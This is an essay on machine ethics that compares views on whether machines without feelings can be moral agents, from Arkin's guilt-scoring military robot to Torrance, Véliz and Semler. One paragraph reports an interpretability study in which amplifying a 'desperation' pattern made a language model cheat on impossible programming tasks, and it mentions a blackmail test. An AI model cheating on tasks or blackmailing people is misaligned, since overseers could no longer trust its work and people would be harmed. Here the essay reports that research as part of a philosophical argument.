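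A much narrower use of emotion did reach a working simulation. *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems* (Arkin, Ulam and Wagner, 2016) describes a military robot whose software keeps a running score for guilt. After each attack, the robot compares the damage with its prediction. Unexpected harm raises the score, and criticism from human operators can too. The score cannot fall during the mission unless an operator intervenes. As it passes a series of thresholds, the software disables the robot's weapons, starting with the most destructive.

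In one simulated mission, an unmanned helicopter bombed an enemy unit after predicting no harm to civilians. The attack killed two noncombatants and badly damaged a building. The software gave one point for each death, 50 for underestimating civilian casualties by one level and 25 for underestimating the structural damage. It then multiplied the total by 0.75 because the mission was of medium military importance:

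0.75 × (2 × 1 + 1 × 50 + 1 × 25) = 57.75

This was enough to disable the bombs. The helicopter then attacked with missiles, which killed more civilians than predicted. The score reached the maximum of 100, and the software disabled all the remaining weapons, though the helicopter could still have carried out reconnaissance.

Arkin and colleagues chose the weights arbitrarily and offer the simulation only as a proof of concept. If the robot had predicted the same two deaths, and the importance of the target had allowed for them, they would have added at most 1.5 points. On a mission of high importance, the multiplier would have been 0.5, and the whole attack would have added only 38.5 points. The score therefore mostly measures how far the harm exceeded what the robot expected and what its commanders would accept. This is very different from human guilt, and Arkin and colleagues state that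 the robot does not feel guilt.

In LIDA, feelings would influence what an agent notices and considers before it acts. Arkin's guilt score matters only after something has gone wrong, and it only takes weapons away from the robot. But it is easy to inspect, and a care robot could use something similar. If the robot unexpectedly hurt a patient during a lift, it could stop lifting people until a technician had examined it. In *Moral Emotions for Robots*, Arkin hopes to extend the approach to compassion, empathy and remorse in robots that look after children or the elderly. He also warns that artificial emotions are designed to encourage people to become attached to machines.

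### Whether a symbol can do the work of a feeling

Wallach and colleagues ask whether a valence that is only a symbol or a formula, with no bodily feeling, would carry "the full import of the feeling" into the choice of action. A designer can make the number as large as necessary, so strength alone should not be the difficulty. Reproducing the other effects of a feeling would be harder. A frightened person notices different things, remembers earlier dangers and moves differently, and the fear changes as the situation does. LIDA has places for many of these effects, but designers would have to implement each one correctly.

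Later research on large language models provides some evidence that representations of emotion can affect behaviour. *Emotions Where Art Thou* (2025) showed that altering models' internal activity could change the emotion expressed in rewritten text, in several languages. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, studied choices with more moral significance. They had Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.5 write stories about characters with 171 different emotions, identified the internal pattern typical of each emotion, and then strengthened or weakened some of these patterns while the model worked. On programming tasks that were impossible to complete honestly, the model cheated about 5 per cent of the time when they suppressed the desperation pattern and about 70 per cent when they amplified it. A representation can therefore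 strongly affect behaviour whether or not the system feels anything, a question that Sofroniew and colleagues leave open. Valence alone did not explain the effects, because amplifying either happiness or sadness made the model less likely to commit blackmail in another test. This gives some support to LIDA's use of a separate node for each feeling. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) adds that a model can represent fear while attributing it to a user or a fictional character, so the pattern need not be the model's own emotion.

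### Danielson on copying human morality

Wallach and Allen knew that an engineer might prefer Arkin's approach. They write that his architecture "owes little to what is known of human cognitive architecture" (quoted in Danielson's review for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews). They see nothing wrong with that as a way of getting a job done, but choose to model human cognition and emotion instead.

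Danielson also objects to this choice because human morality treats moral agents as equals, while robots are expendable. A soldier who kills a noncombatant may be able to plead self-defence, but a robot has no such right. A designer who copied human morality too faithfully might give a robot an unwanted concern for its own survival. Danielson thinks a good design also depends on who will be responsible for the machine. When he wrote in 2009, trucks increasingly carried data recorders but few private cars did. A company that owns trucks may want a record of how its employees drive, whereas private owners have little reason to collect evidence against themselves. Designers cannot tell from a model of the human mind whether a care robot should keep such a record.

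Although Wallach and colleagues don't think a machine has to copy people, they start from human cognition because it is the only available model of general intelligence or moral decision making, apart from what some animals can do. This is a good reason to start there, but it doesn't justify keeping every human trait. For example, the shrinking timer builds impatience into LIDA. People often have to act before they have answered every objection, but a care robot could call a nurse if its time runs out with an objection unresolved.

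## Whether a machine without feelings can be a moral agent

A care robot that calls a nurse at the right moment has behaved well, but that doesn't mean anyone could blame it for failing to call. Wallach and Allen think engineers can mostly ignore that issue. In a passage from *Moral Machines* that Allen posted in an online forum in 2011, they write that "it doesn't really matter whether artificial systems are genuine moral agents", and that people need machines that act as much like moral agents as possible either way.

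Wallach and Allen worry that designers and users might use the label "moral agent" to shift blame onto the machine, and that companies might want robots to have separate legal status, like a corporation's, to limit their own liability. They answer that responsibility doesn't work this way among people. Someone who hires a contract killer can't plead that the killer should have applied his own ethical standards. But a contract killer carries out an order, so the comparison is less helpful when a robot that has been learning in a patient's home for two years does something nobody ordered or foresaw.

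In *Moral zombies*, Véliz (2021) finds it unsatisfying to set aside the question of whether machines are moral agents, because much depends on the answer. If they are not, somebody else has to take responsibility for what they do. If they are, people should presumably be able to sue them, jail them and grant them rights.

### Torrance's organic view

Steve Torrance of Middlesex University worked out the strictest answer, first in *A Robust View of Machine Ethics* (2005) and then, under the name "organic view", in *Ethics and consciousness in artificial agents* (2008). The argument's two main premises are that only a being that can feel can be a moral agent, or an object of moral concern in its own right, and that only organisms can feel. A computer-controlled robot is therefore neither, however human its behaviour. The view doesn't rule out artificial organisms. If somebody built a living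 thing that maintained itself, Torrance would no longer call it a machine.

Torrance offers a hard case against the premise about agency. In it, the owners of a ski resort let a computer decide each day whether a slope is safe to open. If it opens the slope in dangerous conditions, people may in some sense hold it accountable. They would not do the same with a faulty cable car, though neither machine has interests of its own. Torrance admits that such cases challenge the premise. Its defenders have to reply that the computer is not a proper source of moral action, because only something that can fare well or badly can be one.

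Defenders of the organic view can find support in a school of biology that describes organisms as self-maintaining. A living cell constantly exchanges material with its surroundings to keep itself going, so some things are good or bad for the cell itself. A machine has only the purposes that people give it or read into it. This difference is real, but bacteria also maintain themselves, and hardly anyone thinks they feel pain or have duties. Self-maintenance is therefore not enough for feeling, and defenders of the organic view still have to show that it is necessary.

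In his 2008 paper, Torrance ties moral agency to "empathic rationality", a kind of reasoning that depends on the capacity to feel. He thinks computational systems are unlikely to be sentient, and so unlikely to reason this way. He says researchers in machine ethics have to take this position seriously, but that it may be wrong.

Wallach and colleagues took the organic view seriously in 2011. They replied mainly that a machine can respond appropriately to many moral challenges without empathy, and added that it was too early to judge what synthetic emotions might achieve. The reply is reasonable, but it concerns performance rather than agency. A computer that opens and closes ski slopes could do so perfectly for years, and a defender of the organic view would still deny that it was an agent. Torrance (2014) noted that Wallach and colleagues were mainly asking how to model conscious ethical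 decisions, while he was asking which machines deserve ethical consideration, as agents or as beings that others can wrong.

Wallach and colleagues also conceded that if only organisms can be moral agents, silicon machines will never get beyond "a kind of deductive empathy". A care robot would work out from a wince and a medical record that a woman is in pain, without feeling any of it. That would be enough for much of its job, since it could still stop lifting her, fetch a cushion and warn the next nurse.

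They then suggested reversing Torrance's premise. If empathy requires experience, evidence that a machine is sensitive to what others feel might also be evidence that it is conscious. This reasoning is risky because language models score highly on tests of emotional intelligence, and they could do so by inference from an enormous amount of human writing, which is again deductive empathy. Sensitivity to feelings is evidence of consciousness only if something rules out that explanation.

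### Moral zombies

Véliz reaches a similar conclusion but relies much less on biology. In the philosophy of mind, a zombie is an imaginary creature physically identical to a person but without any experience. A moral zombie gives to charity, keeps promises, insults and betrays people as humans do, but it feels no pleasure when it saves a life or guilt when it ends one. Véliz thinks such a creature is conceivable but could not be a moral agent. She sees today's algorithms as partial moral zombies because they help decide who gets a job or goes to jail without feeling anything.

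Véliz begins with eight meanings of autonomy and finds that most have no bearing on whether something is a moral agent. Even a tornado, for instance, can act without human help. She argues that a moral agent must be able to govern itself, which requires the ability to respond to reasons. If a robot sees someone struggling with heavy groceries, it may offer to carry them, as a person might. The person would be responding to the other's aching arms as a reason to help. Véliz thinks that for the robot they only trigger an instruction, because it has no desires and no idea what aching arms feel like. She concludes that a robot without feelings can't value anything and therefore can't act for moral reasons.

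The step to question is Véliz's claim that understanding harm requires feeling. A few people are born unable to feel physical pain. A nurse with this condition could know very well that pain is terrible for her patients and work hard to relieve it for their sake. Véliz could answer that the nurse has been frightened, lonely and sad, and understands her patients' pain through those experiences. That seems right, but it makes the claim narrower. On Véliz's view, an agent must then have felt something, though not necessarily the particular harm it understands.

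Another part of Véliz's argument is dated. She wrote in 2021 that we can't persuade an algorithm by giving it good reasons and can only program it. People now routinely give language models reasons in ordinary English, and the models often change what they do. Véliz could reply that the words merely cause the change. But words also cause changes in people, so she needs a way to distinguish responding to a reason from merely being affected by a sentence that states one. She relies on caring to make that distinction, so her argument again depends on the premise that only beings with feelings can care.

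Véliz also makes a claim that conflicts with functional morality. The philosopher James Moor distinguished explicit ethical agents, which can identify ethical problems and work out solutions, from full ethical agents, which also have consciousness, intentionality and free will. Véliz thinks the two categories are the same, because nothing without sentience will identify ethical problems and respond to them adequately. If "adequately" means giving an acceptable response, this is a prediction about behaviour, and it looks much weaker than it did in 2021, because language models regularly identify the ethical problem in situations they have not met before. If it means responding for the right reasons, that evidence doesn't count against her claim, but the claim then gives an engineer no reason to expect an unfeeling care robot to treat anyone badly.

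### Agency without consciousness

Semler (2025) defends the opposite view in *On Artificial Moral Agency*, a doctoral thesis that Véliz helped to supervise. Semler begins with TJ, an extraterrestrial who speaks English and gets on with people but whose internal workings scientists don't understand. Some people would immediately call TJ a moral agent and others would refuse, so intuition is a poor guide and we need criteria.

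In a separate article, Semler gives four conditions for moral agency: the capacity to act, possession of moral concepts, responsiveness to moral reasons, and moral understanding. Semler argues that an entity could meet all four without phenomenal consciousness, and could then act for moral reasons and be responsible for what it did. On this account, a care robot would need to grasp what makes an act cruel, recognise cruelty in unfamiliar forms, and refrain from an act because it was cruel, but it would not need to have suffered. Véliz would say that nothing without feelings could grasp what makes an act cruel. Both agree that a moral agent must understand what it is doing, but they disagree about whether understanding pain includes knowing what pain is like.

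Semler finds in the thesis that large language models and reinforcement learning systems are not agents of any kind, because they have no mental states and so can't act intentionally. Semler reaches this result under two rival theories of mental states. Interpretivists hold that something has beliefs and desires if attributing them makes the best sense of its behaviour, while representationalists look for internal states that stand for things in the world and play the right role in producing action. Semler also finds that these systems have only minimal moral competence.

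The thesis dates from January 2025, and later progress could more easily undermine its finding about competence than its finding about mental states, which doesn't depend on test scores in the same way. Even so, Sofroniew and colleagues later identified emotion patterns in Claude Sonnet 4.5 that are internal representations, and changing them changed what the model did. A representationalist would have to explain why these patterns don't count, or why they fall short of what intention requires.

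Semler also separates two kinds of moral agent. A deontic agent can act wrongly, and a responsible agent can also properly be blamed. Both must be able to act intentionally, which Semler thinks no current system can do, so the distinction does not yet help to classify robots that fall between simple appliances and adult humans.

Semler argues that handing moral decisions to AI systems is wrong even when their output is accurate and reliable, because it turns what should be a moral action into mere behaviour. If so, it matters a great deal in practice whether the machine is a genuine agent, which counts against Wallach and Allen. The argument is persuasive where a person would otherwise have decided. For example, somebody ought to take on the decision whether to keep pressing a confused man to take his pills. The argument is weaker at night in a house with no nurse, where nobody would act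 if the robot didn't.

### Whether the appearance of emotion is enough

Mark Coeckelbergh, a philosopher of technology, compares a robot that only follows rules to a psychopath, because it can state the rule against hurting people but feels no aversion to hurting them. He accepts that morality may depend on emotions, that existing robots have none, and that nobody knows how to tell whether a future robot has them. He proposes building robots that learn to appear emotional and moral. He thinks this is less deceptive than it sounds, since people can't inspect each other's minds either and already rely on appearances when they treat one another as moral.

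The psychopath comparison counts against this remedy. Some psychopaths are very good at seeming to care, which is part of what makes them dangerous. A sad face would not make a rule-following robot safer unless whatever produced the face also influenced its choices, as feelings are supposed to in LIDA. People also have some reason to trust each other's expressions, because they know that others have bodies and upbringings much like their own, whereas a robot's expression may reflect only what its manufacturer wanted customers to see.

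Coeckelbergh raised a version of this danger himself in the 2011 forum, when he told Allen that people might come to trust machines that only seem moral. He suggested stopping at operational morality and keeping humans involved, preferably very wise ones. He thought a device that prevents drunk driving needs nothing more than operational morality.

The essay discussed in the forum answers that example well. Allen writes that a breathalyser wired to the ignition would stop every drunk driver, including one who had a couple of drinks with dinner and now has a four-year-old in the back seat who needs urgent medical help. A more sensitive car could estimate the risk of an accident from the traffic, let the driver override the lock, and record who took responsibility.

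Allen's direct replies in the forum are less satisfying. He asked why people would insist on human overseers for machines with some moral sensitivity when they don't insist on them for machines with none. He also thought it would be less obvious who should oversee a driverless delivery car with nobody on board, and left open whether the market would drive out more expensive supervised systems. These are real difficulties for human oversight, but they don't show that people should do without it. He simply suspected that deception would cause less trouble than Coeckelbergh feared. But a lonely patient who takes his pills because the robot looked hurt has acted on a false belief about the robot, even though he might be glad of it.

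### What happens to guilt and conscience

Anthony Beavers worries about what machine ethics will do to the human idea of morality. *Moral Machines and the Threat of Ethical Nihilism* starts from Alan Turing's 1950 prediction that by the end of the century people would speak of machines thinking without expecting to be contradicted. Beavers suspects that the prediction came true partly because the meaning of "thinking" changed. It came to mean a kind of computation and no longer included thoughtfulness, insight or wisdom, much as people now call a phone smart but not wise.

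The word "moral" could come to refer only to behaviour. Allen and two colleagues proposed a Moral Turing Test in 2000, in which a machine's moral performance must compare well with a person's, and Wallach and Allen return to the idea in the book. Beavers (2011), in *Moral machines and the threat of ethical nihilism*, argues that if passing such a test were all there is to being moral, conscience and guilt would be just one way of producing good behaviour. Because a machine can do without them, they would no longer be part of morality, and responsibility would be only a question of what caused the harm. White, in *Autonomous Reboot*, describes the result as a world in which an agent's place in a chain of causes has replaced conscience, duty and free will.

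Wallach and Allen can fairly reply that they never claim functional morality is the whole of morality, and that they treat full moral agency as a separate status that a well-behaved machine may lack. But Beavers is describing a gradual change in how people talk, and telling readers that genuine agency "doesn't really matter" probably encourages it. Wallach came close to the same worry in a later interview (Shelton 2016, *Shaping tomorrow's smart machines*). He says that success in building intelligent machines strengthens a scientific tendency to mechanise human nature, though he adds that the difficulty of building moral ones shows how remarkable people are.

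Another reply is that guilt is useful, so designers will have reasons to keep it. Imagining guilt often stops people from acting, and feeling it often leads them to change. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* argues that robots that follow fixed rules will not succeed in human social situations, since even a self-checkout till needs a person nearby for unusual cases. Humans learn what a new situation requires partly from moral criticism, and a robot would have to learn from it too. Arkin's guilt score is a crude early version of this, since operators' criticism can raise it.

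Beavers could accept all of that and still object, because a score that adjusts behaviour serves the function of guilt without the experience of having done wrong. This loss mainly affects the person who was injured. If a robot bruises a woman while lifting her, a lower lifting speed protects her next time, but she may also want somebody to be sorry. A nurse or the manufacturer can still be sorry. The nihilism Beavers warns of follows only if people begin to judge one another by the standard they use for robots and stop expecting remorse from the nurse as well.

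### How a machine would grow up

Children don't start out as full moral agents either, and adults spend years helping them become so. In a 2012 response, Michael Pritchard points out that Wallach and Allen talk seriously about incremental progress towards full agency but leave important questions about moral development unanswered. He asks whether a partly formed machine could have a comparable moral education.

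Wallach and Allen discuss learning at length, but a learning mechanism does not amount to an upbringing. A six-year-old practises honesty and kindness on small matters, and adults remain responsible for the results, but a care robot would already be lifting patients while its judgement was half-formed. Parents can also work with a child's desire for approval and dread of disgrace, which make correction meaningful before the child understands the reasons for it. A reward signal can change a machine's behaviour without such feelings, and whether the result would be moral education or only training is much the same dispute as the one between Véliz and Semler.

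Machines have one advantage here, because engineers can copy what one system has learned into others. One long, careful upbringing could serve thousands of robots, but every copy would also inherit any flaw the teachers missed.

As White recounts, Ryan Tonkens argued in 2009 that a machine with moral agency in Kant's sense would have to be free, and therefore able to do wrong, whereas machine ethicists want a machine that is reliably good. Building such a being to serve human purposes would also treat it merely as a means, which Kant's ethics forbids. White concludes that people should create such agents properly and give them rights. A hospital that wants safe lifting could more simply avoid the problem by not buying that kind of robot. Tonkens's argument is a good reason to doubt that engineers should aim for full moral agency, even if it is possible.

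### Wallach and Allen's later views

In his 2011 essay, Allen describes functional morality as a modest goal that engineers could reach with technology available then or within five to ten years, and treats full human-level agency as science fiction. The essay restates the book's position. *Colin Allen on Moral Machines in the NYTimes* (2012), a post on the book's blog, praises the essay as a summary of where the field stood.

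In the forum, Allen acknowledges the criticism that the book concentrated on loading machines with capacities and paid too little attention to the larger systems of people and machines around them. This change of emphasis brought him nearer to Danielson, who wanted more use of human overseers. Allen's joint papers with Wallach and Franklin had left open whether phenomenal consciousness was necessary. He now says that some elements of consciousness are undeniable, but that "qualia", the felt qualities of experience, are too mysterious and contentious to be a criterion for moral agency. His reason is practical, since nobody can apply a test that depends on detecting qualia. Torrance and Véliz could agree that qualia are hard to detect and still hold that feeling is what makes an agent, because a criterion can be correct even if people can't tell when something meets it.

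In his 2016 interview with Shelton, Wallach seems at first to have moved the other way. He says that machines can factor moral considerations into their choices in very limited contexts, but that explicit moral judgement across many contexts depends on fully understanding the situation. He says this will require consciousness and other capabilities that researchers don't know how to build. He adds that reason alone is not enough, and gives much the same list of suprarational faculties as before.

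But "will require" is firmer than the position in the book, where Wallach and Allen were willing to find out by building. How much firmer depends on which kind of consciousness he meant, which is unclear from the interview. If he meant functional consciousness, the statement is close to the 2011 paper and compatible with Allen's remark about qualia. If he meant phenomenal consciousness, he had moved towards Torrance's view without giving an argument for it. The statement also assumes that a machine's moral judgements would stay confined to narrow settings until researchers solved consciousness. Language models have since weakened that assumption, because they produce moral judgements about medicine, war and family quarrels. A defender of Wallach's claim now has to show that these judgements lack the full understanding he had in mind, and that consciousness would supply it.
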